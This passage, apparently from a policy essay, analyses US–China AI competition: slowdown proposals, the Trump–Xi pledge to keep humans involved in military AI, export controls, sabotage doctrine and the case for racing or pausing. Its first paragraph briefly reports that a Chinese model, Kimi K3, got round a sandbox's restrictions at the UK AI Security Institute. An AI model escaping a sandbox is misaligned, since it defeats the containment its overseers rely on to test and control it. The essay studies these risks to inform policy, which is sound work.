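A lag of 6 to 12 months would offer little protection, because China would reach today's American level within a year even if it never caught up. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute. Chinese companies are also pursuing automated research, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

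Beijing may also have a more immediate fear that people will use AI to tear society apart, as Catherine Thorbecke argues in her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). This is closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms than to a takeover by superintelligence. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AI to match people, but not to far surpass them. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming have little reason to plan for a threshold that depends on it.

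### Guardrails without details

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

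Both descriptions come from American officials, and Bessent gave his while listing the trip's major achievements. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. The scope of the agreement is also unclear. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes a promise that covers only major military decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

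If Bessent's account is right, the promise covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but sets a weaker requirement, since an officer who approves a list of targets at 20 seconds each counts as "involved". The promise is about people handing decisions to machines, so it rests on the assumption that control would be lost gradually. Nobody has yet said what the "joint guardrails" are, so it is unclear whether they rest on the same assumption.

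### Spying and export controls, but no open sabotage

Neither the United States nor China seems to have publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects, and no confirmed act of sabotage seems to have become public. *Chips, spies and a lame duck* (Kuo and Kuo, 2026) discusses allegations of Chinese spying and of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China through a company in Singapore. The United States also tightened a ban on Chinese companies around the time of the Shenzhen meeting.

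The lack of known sabotage is weak evidence that neither government has adopted Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because the doctrine would begin with secret attacks that might look like ordinary faults. The lack of public threats is stronger evidence, since a threat deters only if the rival knows about it, but the two governments could have exchanged threats in private. Export controls slow a rival whether control over AI would be lost at a sharp threshold or gradually, so the case for them doesn't depend on which is right.

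### Why words and conduct differ

A state that sees the danger may still reject a slowdown because of its terms. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping US export controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Amodei supports three more bills on chips. To Beijing, this could look like a request to stay behind, and the state newspaper *Global Times* attacked his September proposal as a "Cold War" tactic. In the earlier 20-step example, a state one step behind gains by catching up and adds no danger by doing so. It would refuse to freeze the gap even if it was terrified of losing control.

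Commercial interest makes companies' warnings hard to interpret. Scientific American reports that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it confidentially filed to sell shares, and that sceptics saw the call as a business strategy. AI stocks fell after the September statements, but Anthropic's shares rose about 8% after it announced its delay and waiting period, according to a Reuters report cited in Michael Parekh's newsletter. If investors reward restraint, it is less of a sacrifice and so weaker evidence of fear. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that safety concerns would delay his company's share sale, which would be a greater sacrifice.

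Governments have a similar conflict of interest. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of US economic output next year, so a president who slowed AI development could also slow the economy.

Each side also acts on a guess about what its rivals will do. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down but can't, because China won't. Many who make this argument, he says, admit they are not experts on China. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who reasons similarly about rival companies. Liu expects AI to match his own programming within a year, but sees no point in holding back because others would build it anyway.

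The argument for racing depends heavily on confidence that China won't slow down. Under the assurance-game payoffs used at the start, racing is better only if the probability that the rival will race is at least eight-ninths. Lifland would have America test that belief by pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then trying to negotiate. If China kept racing, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so China would have to take part. A three-month pause that China ignored would use up half of a 6-month lead or a quarter of a 12-month lead.
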